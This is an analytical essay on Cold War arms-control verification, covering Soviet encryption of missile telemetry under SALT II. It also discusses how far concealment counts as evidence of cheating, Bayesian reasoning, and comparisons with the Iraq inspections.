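Nearly all of these motives for secrecy predate SALT, which supports the view that it was a habit. But Soviet leaders could relax secrecy when they wanted something from foreigners, as they had with German engineers in the 1920s and Western observers in 1936. So the secrecy of the 1970s and 1980s was also a choice, although a government that was complying with the treaties might well have made the same one.

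### Who decided what was secret

Soviet officers also kept secrets from their own side. SIPRI recounts that early in SALT, the diplomats on the Soviet delegation knew little about the weapons under discussion, and the officers were reluctant to tell them. This is good evidence of habit, because keeping their own colleagues ignorant gained the officers nothing against the Americans. But it also made Soviet assurances less valuable, since the diplomats could give false assurances in good faith. Krass thought the situation had improved considerably since the early 1970s.

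The Soviet Union had no law on state secrets. Tsypkin describes how the secrecy system worked, using findings that appeared in the Soviet press in 1989, after several Soviet agencies had begun a joint study of it. Lower-level managers recommended what to classify, and their ministry usually agreed. The KGB enforced the decisions but did not make all of them. Ministries mostly ignored their own rules for declassifying old information. No single person or body was responsible for national policy on secrets.

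This looks very different from the centrally run effort described in Reagan's secret directive on maskirovka. But Tsypkin also cites evidence for central direction from a defector who wrote as Viktor Suvorov and insisted that a chief directorate of the General Staff managed strategic deception. Tsypkin does not say whether he believed Suvorov.

Both accounts could be right, because ministries could have classified documents out of habit while General Staff planners worked on deception. The General Staff also ran military censorship, which decided what newspapers could print about the armed forces. Its head said in 1989 that he could more easily list what was forbidden than what was permitted.

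Neither account is fully reliable. The KGB took part in the official study, and a finding that blamed the ministries suited it. The defence ministry is not on Tsypkin's list of participants, so the findings may apply better to factories and laboratories than to missile ranges. Neither account identifies who ordered the encryption of missile tests. If industrial ministries did it by default, they would probably have encrypted almost everything, but if the General Staff gave the order, it may have had the treaties in mind.

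### The clumsy cheater

In *Technology and politics*, Krass also wrote that one could hardly imagine a clumsier way to conceal a violation than encryption. If the Soviets were developing the SS-25 in breach of SALT II's limit of one new type of missile, encrypting its tests would not have hidden it, because the United States had other ways of following the flights. Encryption would instead have drawn attention to the missile by adding an even more obvious violation. The Soviets also had every reason to expect that Washington would assume the worst and use the affair to justify its own stretching of the treaty. Pike and Rich similarly noted that the encryption had led the Americans to scrutinise the SS-25 more closely.

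However, encryption can be useful even to a government whose missile is already known. The dispute over the SS-25 was about whether its measurements made it a new type, and telemetry was an important source for some of those measurements. A government that encrypts telemetry may look guilty, but it may also gain by leaving its accuser with a suspicion instead of proof, especially if the accuser has to persuade sceptical allies. Richard Perle testified that the administration had delayed its charges partly because some allies took the violations less seriously.

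The administration's supporters also answered that Moscow did not much fear exposure. One critic, whom Krass quotes at length, argued that evidence of a major violation was the last thing any American government wanted, and that the Soviets knew this and chose violations ambiguous enough for Washington to explain away.

In a 1983 article now in the Reagan Library, Senator Wallop drew on a 1961 essay by the strategist Fred Iklé to explain why a democratic leader might not accuse another country of violating a treaty. If the violator admits nothing, the leader may doubt that the evidence will convince the public. An accusation would also commit him to a more expensive defence policy, and he may have staked his reputation on the agreement. As long as talks continue, it never seems a good time to accuse the other side. Iklé's example was Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who admitted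 that fear of losing an election had kept him from saying that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles.

The General Advisory Committee's classified study offered some support. In pages the Reagan Library has released, the panel found that the United States had rarely stopped a violation even after verifying it. The panel's one clear exception was the removal of Soviet offensive weapons from Cuba in 1962. If the panel was right, Moscow had faced few consequences for getting caught.

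The reply fits the 1970s best. According to SIPRI's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of Krass's book, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all reported excellent compliance with SALT, and the Reagan administration rejected SALT on the same evidence. Wallop's allies could argue that three presidents had ignored violations. Krass concluded instead that people tend to use evidence to confirm their existing attitudes. The change of verdict fits both explanations, so it does not help much in choosing between them.

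This reply is harder to sustain after 1981, when Reagan's officials were willing to accuse the Soviets in public and the Soviets kept encrypting. If Moscow had been relying on American indulgence, it would probably have become more careful when that indulgence ended. The critics could answer that Reagan kept observing the SALT limits until 1986, so the accusations had done Moscow little practical harm. But encrypting nearly everything was easy to condemn, so it would also be a strange way to create just enough ambiguity.

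Krass dismissed the critics' argument as "primitive" and said its real target was arms control itself. That may have been true of some critics, but it does not answer their argument.

The Krasnoyarsk radar is a more serious problem for Krass's side. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists found it implausible that the radar was part of an illegal missile defence, because the Soviets had not tried to hide it. They thought it was probably meant to guide attacks on satellites, and that the ABM Treaty might allow it. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it was a violation. So the Soviets had committed at least one breach that was visible to any reconnaissance satellite. This undermines the assumption that Soviet leaders would avoid a blatant breach because of the political consequences. It does not refute Krass's narrower point, because the radar was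 not a way of hiding something else.

### Krass's other explanations

Habit can't fully explain the encryption, because the Soviets began it only in the mid-1970s. *Technology and politics* traces the start to espionage, through which the Soviets learned how much American satellites could pick up. This partly answers the objection that habit doesn't explain why concealment grew. A secretive military will try to stop any leak it discovers, so it may conceal more because the other side's monitoring has improved.

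Krass also suggested that the Soviets might be using encryption as leverage or in response to what they saw as American violations, or that it might reflect quarrels within their leadership. He thought all of these motives could be present at once. He offered little direct evidence for them, and they are not equally plausible.

The explanation with the most support is that the Soviets used encryption as leverage, to give Washington a reason to ratify SALT II and to settle the limits on encryption in the SCC. SIPRI reports that the Soviets had apparently bargained over encryption before, offering during the SALT II negotiations to accept a limited ban if the United States gave up cruise missiles entirely. But the encryption started before there was a treaty to ratify, so leverage can explain only why the Soviets continued or expanded it.

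It is harder to judge whether the Soviets encrypted in retaliation. They had grievances, including the Senate's failure to ratify SALT II and American plans for two new land-based missiles, the MX and the Midgetman. Pike and Rich dated the heavy encryption that troubled American officials from 1981, after the treaty had stalled. That timing fits retaliation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the Soviets had new missiles to test. A government that is retaliating usually wants the other side to know why, but the Soviets were telling the Americans that their encryption did not impede verification at all.

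Soviet officers kept facts from their own diplomats in SALT I, which shows that there was friction between soldiers and civilians. A military that disliked arms control might have encrypted its tests over the diplomats' objections. But Krass himself observed that the Soviet record on compliance questions showed no sign of a bias towards the military, and he inferred that the political leadership had found some way to control the military.

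All these explanations weaken the charge that the Soviets were hiding illegal missiles, but leverage and retaliation make the encryption look more deliberate. If Moscow was withholding data to put pressure on Washington, it knew that Washington needed the data, and withholding it would come close to the deliberate concealment the treaties forbade. Habit is a more innocent explanation, because an officer who encrypts everything by reflex may not be thinking about verification at all.

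### What a habit of secrecy could shelter

A habit of secrecy also makes cheating easier. A ministry that classifies its work by default can hide an illegal programme without a special order, and officers who tell foreigners nothing will not disclose violations. So even if Soviet secrecy came from habit, outsiders could not conclude from this that the Soviet Union was complying with its treaties.

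Tsypkin attributed the secrecy to self-interest as well as habit, and he wrote that the Soviet elite had seen no reason, in its values or interests, not to deceive the capitalist world. He found that the military misled the public when the stakes were low as well as when they were high. For instance, it had left civilian employees in East Germany out of its troop counts, falsely claiming that they received no military training. Small deceptions like this support the view that the secrecy was habitual. But the same habit served the Soviets when they denied for years that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation. Civilians eventually admitted the violation, while the military command avoided the subject or argued against admitting anything.

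Routine censorship could also serve a treaty purpose. In October 1989 the newspaper *Pravda* printed an interview in which the head of the Soviet navy called the *Tbilisi*, a new warship in the Black Sea, an aircraft carrier. Tsypkin points out that the Montreux Convention bars aircraft carriers from the Turkish straits, which the ship would have to pass through to reach the open sea. The ship was too big to hide, but within days *Pravda* published a correction calling it a "heavy aircraft carrying cruiser".

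Secrecy was also more dangerous for some weapons than for others. Brown's double bind relied on the assumption that militarily important cheating would be large enough to see, which is reasonable for missile silos but not for germ weapons. In 1976 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency conceded that the ban on biological weapons was hard to verify, particularly in relatively closed societies. As SIPRI recounts, the agency still thought the ban worthwhile because the weapons had doubtful military use. That judgement concerned how much cheating would matter and gave no assurance that the Soviets were complying.

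Secrecy also affected the two countries unequally. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, Dewey argued that American openness could give Moscow a confidence that Soviet "obsessive secrecy" denied Washington. Krass agreed about this difference but thought that Americans exaggerated the problem. He quoted William Colby, a former CIA director, as saying that American intelligence had been penetrating Soviet secrecy for thirty years.

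Krass wrote that nobody had yet discovered a secret Soviet violation meant to gain a surprise military advantage. Sceptics liked to reply to such claims that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. Krass called this a tautology, and he was right that it is no evidence of cheating, because it would be equally true of an honest country. But it does limit what he could conclude from the record, since a well-hidden violation would not have been discovered.

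Tsypkin thought the United States could not be certain of Soviet compliance until Soviet citizens themselves had the right to know about military matters. The Soviet legislature had set up a defence committee that might have helped, but defence executives, senior officers and party officials dominated it, and it told the public nothing of substance.

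## When concealment counts as evidence of cheating

Everyone in the American debate expected the Soviet Union to hide things if it was cheating, which here means breaking some limit other than the concealment rule itself, for example by testing an illegal missile. They disagreed about what a complying Soviet Union would have done. Those who saw bad faith thought it would seldom have scrambled its missile-test data, because it would have had little reason to, while those who saw military habit thought it would have hidden the same things nearly every time. The dispute is therefore partly about how likely a complying Soviet Union was to hide things. The lower that probability, the more strongly concealment suggests cheating.

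### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a state is cheating divided by its probability if the state is complying. A ratio of 1 means the observation is equally likely either way, so it should not change anyone's estimate of whether the state is cheating.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that a state is cheating, or odds of 0.25, and that a cheating state would conceal its tests 95 percent of the time. The numbers in this example are assumptions, since nobody has measured such rates for the Soviet Union. If a complying state would conceal its tests 85 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.85, or about 1.12. Observing concealment then raises the odds to 0.28, a chance of about 22 percent. If a complying state would conceal its tests only 10 percent of the time, the ratio is 9.5 and the chance of cheating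 rises to about 70 percent.

The analyst has seen the same concealment in both cases, and only the assumption about how often complying states conceal has changed. How reliably cheats conceal hardly matters. If they always did, the probability of cheating would rise only from 22 to 23 percent. Arguments that a cheat needs secrecy therefore add little to the case that a state is cheating.

If concealment raises suspicion, openness has to lower it. With the 85 percent figure, an analyst who saw a state leave its tests open would lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 8, a much larger change than concealment produced. If the analyst suspected the Soviets of doctoring their readable telemetry, the estimate would fall less, but it could not rise as long as concealment also counted against them.

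The ratio also depends on how precisely the analyst describes what happened. Almost any secretive state is likely to practise general secrecy, but it may not be likely to suddenly cover a site that used to be open. Suppose the analyst sees a moderately suspicious change in behaviour, one that is 2.5 times as likely from a cheat as from a compliant state. Multiplying the current odds of 0.28 by 2.5 gives 0.70, which raises the estimate from 22 percent to about 41, a much larger shift than the concealment produced.

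This multiplication assumes that the two observations are independent once one knows whether the state is cheating. Among cheats, those that conceal must be no more likely than the rest to make the change, and the same must hold among complying states. This assumption can easily fail, because a military that discovers a foreign listening post may both encrypt its signals and cover its sites, whether or not it is breaking a treaty. If, among states that already conceal, cheats are only 1.2 times as likely as complying states to make the change, the estimate rises to about 25 percent instead of 41. The same caution applies to the Reagan administration's "pattern" of violations.

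### When monitors see nothing

Whatever its motive, secrecy also makes a clean monitoring record less reassuring. Suppose monitors would catch a cheat 90 percent of the time in an open country and would never accuse a complying state by mistake. If they see nothing, the analyst's estimate of the chance of cheating falls from 20 percent to about 2 percent. In a secretive country, where they would catch a cheat only 30 percent of the time, it falls to about 15 percent. The difference would remain even if cheats and complying states were equally secretive, so that secrecy was no evidence of intent.

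Iraq before 1991 shows that a clean inspection record can be weak evidence of compliance. The Washington Institute recounts that international inspectors had visited Iraq's nuclear sites but missed a nuclear weapons programme that cost billions of dollars. Kenneth Pollack, who worked at the CIA at the time, recalled in an article hosted by Brookings (2016) that the agency's technical analysts had thought Saddam Hussein was much further from a bomb than inspectors later found. A government can reasonably ask a secretive state for more access without accusing it of anything.

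### Why a complying state might refuse inspectors

It seems odd for a complying state to refuse access if access would clear its name. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain such refusals with a mathematical model of two rival states, one of which might arm while the other watches it. In each period, the watching state either offers to settle their disputes or takes a costly step, such as going to war or building up its own forces. The watched state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in weapons.

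A deal has to make cheating unattractive. When the watching state relies only on its own intelligence, the other state will keep the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the value that the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or fighting.
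- G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapons than under punishment.
- k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts payoffs that come later.

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better detection increases the left side, so a deal won't hold if detection falls below a minimum level.

Admitting monitors makes cheating easier to detect. If that were its only effect, some level of access short of perfect would always make a deal possible, however tempting the forbidden weapons were. But inspectors may also learn where a country keeps its forces and how weak they are. Beyond some level of access, the watching state would gain more by using this knowledge in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the deal. A deal is therefore possible only if the access one side needs for reassurance is no more than the other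 can safely give.

A state that intends to comply may still refuse inspectors. Even a state that is arming may have a reason for secrecy other than hiding that fact. In the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, both sides in the model know that the state will arm if there is no deal, but it still keeps monitors out because what they learned would weaken it in a conflict.

Under the model, complying states should also refuse access most often where treaty-limited items sit beside other secrets, and in closed societies where the army owns the factories. Coe and Vaynman contrast the few large plants that make nuclear material with the work of turning that material into a bomb, which could happen at many military bases. A refusal to open a base is therefore easier to explain innocently than a refusal to open a reactor.

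### Iraq

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion. The United Nations had ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and sent inspectors to check. By Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors anyway, almost always at sites linked to Saddam's security.

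Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the Special Security Office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also guarded his life. He had good reason to worry about what inspectors might learn. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

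Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence that it had weapons. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz told Defense Media Network that the obstruction was doing Iraq great political harm, and that analysts believed no rational leader would accept such harm unless he had something to hide. In a 2006 review quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, the CIA admitted that analysts had concentrated on the hunt for weapons and "less on what would be most important for a paranoid dictatorship to protect."

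But the analysts had reasons for suspicion. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. According to extracts in Time from the same CIA review, Iraq had also secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared, along with the evidence. When it later became more open, its disclosures seemed to confirm that it could hide things. This inference was partly reasonable, because admitting past hiding shows skill at hiding as well as new candour, but the analysts gave too little weight to the candour.

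These errors seem to have been honest. The WMD Commission, which investigated the failure for the president, found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence. The Kerr Group, which reviewed it for the CIA, found that analysts had relied heavily on information from before late 1998 and on old, untested assumptions.

Not everyone accepts that Saddam's fear for his safety explains the obstruction. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes a leadership that saw no good way out because both further admissions and further denials made sanctions less likely to end. Saddam also had trouble getting subordinates to carry out his wishes. According to the Belfer Center's seminar summary of her work, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Coe and Vaynman's model treats a state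 as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out this kind of disobedience. But on either explanation, a government that no longer had the weapons still behaved suspiciously.

Coe and Vaynman's further claim that the two countries would have avoided the war if inspections had not threatened Saddam is much less certain. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians of the war into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and the other that it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, even perfect inspections might not have prevented the invasion. Either way, the case shows how analysts can misread secrecy.

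### The American and Soviet talks

Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict between transparency and security throughout the Cold War. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but expose more American secrets. A 1963 paper for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency stated that the Soviets mainly feared giving the Americans targets. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Soviet refusals came from a judgement about what inspectors would learn and were "not the product of habit or ideological commitment." As evidence, they note that in 1959 Moscow accepted inspections in Antarctica, where its other military capabilities were not at risk.

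This challenges the habit reading but doesn't support the bad-faith reading, because a government can make that judgement while keeping every promise. The evidence is also more mixed than their conclusion suggests. They concede that records of internal Soviet discussions are hard to obtain, so for the early decades they rely on public statements and American guesses. In August 1986 the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, told the Politburo that inspections in Europe would expose the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that the military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. That motive is close to the bureaucratic self-interest that Tsypkin described.

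A Soviet refusal to allow inspections was, on its own, weak evidence of cheating, because the United States also resisted inspections for reasons other than hiding banned missiles. In the early 1980s, it proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections in talks on intermediate-range missiles. When a treaty began to look possible, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to visit American plants that worked on stealth aircraft and radar. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether, and Washington retreated from its proposal.

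The negotiators eventually found a way to protect both sides' secrets. At one Soviet factory, the Americans installed a scanner at the gate that could tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by the size of the missile's second stage, without revealing much else about it.

The model fits on-site inspections better than it fits SALT, which relied on satellites and listening posts. The model assumes that a state can keep monitors out but can't make the other side's own intelligence worse. Encrypting telemetry does make it worse, and the Soviets had promised not to do so where it impeded verification. The same reasoning may still apply, because telemetry that reveals throw-weight also helps to reveal accuracy. But the Soviets had less excuse for hiding that telemetry than a state that had never agreed to leave it visible.

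Another weakness of the model is that its monitors never raise a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, and one occurred over Iraq. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, cited an intercepted order to remove references to "nerve agents" to the United Nations as proof of obstruction. A later Pentagon report found that he and American intelligence had misunderstood the order, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*.

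The model also assumes that each side knows what the other stands to lose from inspections. But Coe and Vaynman report that American officials were largely unaware of how much inspections threatened Saddam. If they had known, they would have had much less reason to infer anything from his refusals. The model can therefore explain why a complying state refuses access, but it cannot explain why its rival misreads the refusal.

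### Earlier beliefs about an adversary

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) argued that leaders tend to fit new information into their existing beliefs, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in those beliefs. He gave the example of the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck. For at least ten years after Germany defeated France in 1871, most European statesmen thought Bismarck was planning further aggression, though his main aim was to preserve the existing order. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like his earlier manoeuvres to prepare for war.

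Jervis did not think this was necessarily irrational. Someone with good grounds for thinking the Soviets aggressive should be more suspicious of an ambiguous Soviet act. In the arithmetic above, that belief should affect the starting estimate but not the likelihood ratio, because how often a complying Soviet Union would conceal its tests does not depend on whether the real one is complying. Suppose a hostile observer starts at 60 percent and, because of that hostility, also assumes that a complying state would conceal only 10 percent of the time. That observer ends at about 93 percent, having counted the same opinion twice. With the 85 percent figure, the observer would end at about 63 percent.

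Jervis also thought that leaders overestimate other states' hostility more often than they underestimate it, and that they see other governments as more centralised and coordinated than they are. Both tendencies would lead them to read concealment as bad faith, and the second is a reason to be cautious about the claim that one Soviet office directed the concealment. But Jervis offered these as hypotheses, and he pointed out that suspicion can be justified when missing a real threat would be worse than suspecting wrongly. He also criticised writers who assumed, with little evidence, that the Soviet Union was acting mainly out of fear.

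A fixed belief doesn't show that someone is wrong. Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action into his own theory much as Neville Chamberlain did, and Churchill was right. Senator Wallop's certainty about dictatorships is therefore a reason to check his inference from encryption, but it doesn't prove the inference wrong.

Jervis later argued in *Deterrence and Perception* that leaders also tend to think their own intentions are obvious, so they rarely try to see their actions as an adversary would. Both sides made this mistake over Iraq. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), American analysts came to assume that the regime was deceptive because it had weapons to hide, while Saddam, who knew the true state of his weapons programmes, felt that the Americans must know it too.

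### Four tests

Jervis advised officials to decide in advance what evidence would count for and against their beliefs. The four tests below apply that advice to concealment by looking for what a cheat would do that a complying state with the same secretive habits would not.

First, concealment is stronger evidence of cheating if it starts or spreads after the treaty, or when a suspect programme begins. Secrecy that began long before the treaty and stayed at the same level is about as likely from a complying state as from a cheating one. Any comparison with earlier secrecy has to allow for innocent changes, such as new weapons to test or the discovery that foreigners can read an old signal.

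The second test is whether the concealment focuses on treaty-relevant data. If a state scrambles the measurement that determines whether a missile is legal but leaves similar measurements open on its lawful missiles, habit is a poor explanation. This test requires knowing what the state did not hide. Blanket secrecy makes the test hard to apply but does not clear the state, because a careful cheat might hide everything to conceal a single violation.

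The third is how the state responds to complaints. A complying state that learns its secrecy is hampering verification has some reason to release the missing data or offer another way to check, while a cheating state may be unable to do either without exposing itself. Refusal is weaker evidence of cheating if the complaint was too vague to act on, or if the state is holding out for something in return. Concessions can also be hard to interpret. Iraq repeatedly cheated and then retreated under pressure, which made its later cooperation less believable.

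The fourth is a plausible innocent reason. It should identify a particular secret and explain why the state hides some things and not others. Saddam's fear of assassination is a fairly good example, because the obstruction clustered around his palaces and bodyguards. A general appeal to national security is too broad, because a cheat could say the same. The other side can sometimes check the reason by offering to collect only the data the treaty requires, as the Americans did with the scanner at the factory gate. If the state rejects a workable offer, its excuse is much weaker.

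The results of these tests can overlap, so an analyst should not simply multiply them together. For instance, a new missile may lead a complying state both to encrypt more and to hide exactly the measurements that a treaty limits. Treating those as two separate signs of cheating would count the new missile twice.

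## The dispute over encrypted missile-test data

The Soviets continued to encrypt missile telemetry after accepting a SALT II clause on the subject. By the early 1980s, American listeners could still record the radio signal from a new Soviet missile, but they couldn't read most of it. How much that mattered depends on what they had learned from such signals before.

### What a missile transmits

To learn which parts of a missile work in a test, engineers fill it with instruments that measure temperature, voltage, acceleration, vibration and stress. A transmitter on board broadcasts the readings. As SIPRI explains in a chapter on monitoring technology, the signal goes out in many directions, so anyone with a suitable receiver and a clear line of sight to the missile can record it. A group at the Kettering School in Britain used fairly cheap equipment to record Soviet Soyuz spacecraft this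 way, and found signals that seemed to follow the cosmonauts' heartbeats and breathing.

Recording missile-test data is easier than interpreting it. In tests of the American Trident I missile, engineers used 192 channels and sampled each one 400 times a second, which produced 76,800 numbers every second, all between 0 and 255. A listener can't convert these numbers into measurements without knowing the range each channel covers. For example, if a thermometer covers 50 to 60 degrees in 256 steps and the missile sends the number 50, the temperature is 50/256 of the way up the range, or 51.95 degrees. Listeners got around this problem by comparing many flights. Engineers tend to reuse the same channels and formats because it simplifies their work, so after enough tests the patterns suggest what each number measures.

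Geography made it easier for the Soviets to intercept telemetry. Telemetry from the first part of a flight helps establish the missile's launch weight, but the curvature of the earth hides a low missile from distant receivers. The American launch sites were on the coast, where Soviet trawlers could wait offshore. The Soviet sites were deep inland, so the United States relied on ground stations in countries along the Soviet border, and it lost two of them in the Iranian revolution of 1979. Once a missile rose above about 100 kilometres, more distant stations, aircraft and satellites could pick up its telemetry. At that height the telemetry showed how the last stage manoeuvred as it released its warheads, which helped analysts count the warheads and judge their accuracy.

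### From telemetry to throw-weight

No instrument on a missile measures throw-weight, so analysts had to calculate it. American methods were secret, but the basic physics is not. A rocket stage gets lighter as it burns fuel. If its thrust stays constant, its acceleration rises in proportion, and the size of the rise shows how much mass is left:

m = Δm × a₁ / (a₂ − a₁)

- m is the mass at the moment the last stage burns out.
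- Δm is the mass of fuel burned between two readings, the second of them at burnout.
- a₁ and a₂ are the accelerations that an instrument on board feels at the first and second readings.

In an invented example, a missile's last stage burns 2,300 kilograms of fuel while its acceleration climbs from 30 to 90 metres per second squared. The mass at burnout is 2,300 × 30 / 60, or 1,150 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 300 kilograms, the remaining 850 kilograms are throw-weight.

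If the analyst loses the fuel reading and has to guess from the missile's size that the stage burned 2,600 kilograms, the same calculation gives a mass of 1,300 kilograms at burnout and a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms. Overestimating the fuel by 13 percent raises the estimated throw-weight by 18 percent.

One American official told Robinson (1979), in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, that he worried that encryption could hide the data on fuel flow, because without those data the missile's range, throw-weight and launch-weight would all be hard to determine. A solid-fuel missile such as the SS-25 has no liquid flow to measure, but the pressure inside its motor gives similar information.

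Besides telemetry, analysts had radar, which could track a missile and show its acceleration, and infrared sensors on satellites, which could detect its exhaust. SIPRI stressed that these systems worked best together, because analysts could check one against another. But radar couldn't measure how fast a motor burned its fuel.

### What encryption took away

The sender encrypts digital telemetry by adding a secret string of digits to the data, and the intended receiver decrypts it by subtracting the same string. If the sender never reuses a string, the code is unbreakable in practice. A computer can generate the digits by itself, so there may be nothing for a spy to steal. An official told Robinson that the Soviets used one-time codes of this kind and that an intercontinental missile sent about 50 channels of data during a test. American listeners could still tell that an encrypted channel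 was transmitting but could no longer read its data.

SIPRI mentions an analyst who suspected that the dispute was a misunderstanding. The Soviets were changing from an older form of transmission to a digital one, and people might have mistaken the new format for a code. SIPRI rejected this because the controversy was so intense, but people can quarrel intensely about a mistake. A better reason to reject it is that Soviet negotiators defended a right to encrypt, which they would hardly have done if they were only changing formats.

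A country could also keep test data from foreigners without encrypting it. Robinson reported that the Soviets were developing what American officials called a "tape bucket". The missile would record its measurements on board and drop the tape in a capsule, which would parachute to earth and home in on a beacon. *Technology and politics* mentions another method, in which the missile sends a weak, narrow beam that only the intended ground stations can receive. An agreement that banned only encryption would have allowed both methods.

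### How the two sides wrote the clause

In *CIA warns of need to block cheating*, Beecher (1978) reports that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance went to Moscow in October 1978 to propose a written understanding about which test data each side could encrypt, instead of a complete ban on encryption. The Soviets rejected the proposal. CIA director Stansfield Turner then called for a total ban and warned the White House that without one, he would have to tell senators how hard the treaty would be to verify.

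Washington never formally proposed the ban, according to *Technology and politics*. The official reason was that the Soviets would refuse, but American officials may also have been unable to agree among themselves. The CIA had spent huge sums on satellites that encryption could make useless, while others in the government thought the United States might want to encrypt its own tests. One American negotiator said his country did not encrypt telemetry, but another said many people in the armed forces would object to losing the ability to do so in certain areas.

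Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the delegation, remembered a firmer American position. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he says that the Americans began with "No encryption, period" and gave in that December. Both accounts may be right if the delegation argued for a ban without formally proposing one. Rowny disliked the treaty and later refused to support it, so he had reason to remember the concession as large.

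The decisive talks took place just before Christmas. Vance (1978) reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that on 22 December he and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, were close to agreeing on a principle that neither side would deny telemetry in a way that impeded verification. Gromyko said that this would be a real obligation and that the SCC could consider disputes about it. However, the Soviets had maintained that telemetry was irrelevant to verification, and Gromyko had not withdrawn that claim. If the claim were accepted, no denial of telemetry could impede verification, so the principle would prohibit nothing.

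The next day Vance tried to resolve the disagreement by telling Gromyko that "the 29 July practice", apparently the encryption of a particular test that summer, would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Vance (1978), in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, noted that Gromyko did not contradict him and that Gromyko said he would recommend the text to the Politburo. Talks on other subjects had gone badly that morning, and Carter wrote on the message that the Soviets seemed not to want an agreement yet.

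The Americans could later cite Gromyko's silence, but he had not agreed with them. Robinson reported that the Soviets encrypted a test of their largest missile, the SS-18, that same month, while the two ministers were negotiating. The encryption looks like contempt for the talks, but it could equally have been a way of asserting, before the text was final, that such tests were allowed.

The common understanding attached to SALT II left each side "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information, including its encryption", but forbade "deliberate denial of telemetric information" whenever "such denial impedes verification of compliance" with the treaty. This ban covered every kind of denial, including the tape bucket. Krass thought the Soviets had made a concession by accepting that encryption might sometimes impede verification.

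Rowny called the result a "Catch 22". He complained that the Soviets had promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, then kept those provisions from covering the information the Americans wanted. His complaint was too harsh, because the treaty limited throw-weight and launch-weight, and the data needed to check those limits were covered whether or not the text listed them. But he was right that no one had written down which data those were.

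Dmitri Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, said in 1979 that his country would not encrypt the information essential to verifying the treaty, and that there was no sense in discussing the problem further.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (October 1979) rated American confidence in monitoring most of SALT II's numerical limits as high or nearly so. Limits on the quality of weapons were far harder to monitor, and a few provisions allowed only low confidence. The committee expected the Soviets to continue nearly all their existing concealment and perhaps add to it. It still found that the treaty helped American monitoring, because without one the Soviets could have hidden whatever they liked.

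### The SS-25

The April 1978 *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* records that Gromyko wanted SALT II's exception for one new type of land-based missile to cover only single-warhead missiles. The final treaty allowed more warheads, and the Soviets used their exception for the SS-24, which carried ten. The single-warhead SS-25 was therefore lawful only as an update of the SS-13.

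An updated missile could not differ from the original by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. For a missile with a throw-weight of 800 kilograms, that allowed a change of at most 40 kilograms. Analysts who could not read a missile's telemetry would have struggled to measure its throw-weight that precisely.

Even if the SS-25 counted as an update, its single warhead had to make up at least half of its throw-weight. Without this rule, a country could have tested a missile with one small warhead and a lot of spare capacity, then added more warheads later.

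If the warhead weighed 450 kilograms, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would make up 53 percent of a throw-weight of 850 kilograms, and the missile would pass. It would make up only 45 percent of a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, and the missile would fail. The calculation above produced both throw-weights, and the only difference was a guess about fuel. The missing data could therefore determine whether the United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation.

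The Soviets withheld a great deal of test data. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* put the encrypted share of the SS-25's test data at more than 90 percent, and *Technology and politics* cites American press reports that it had reached 100 percent on several occasions. Neither figure is certain, because Heritage was campaigning against the Soviet record and the press reports were unofficial. Krass found complete encryption hard to reconcile with Ustinov's promise. This understates the conflict, because complete encryption withholds the essential data along with everything else.

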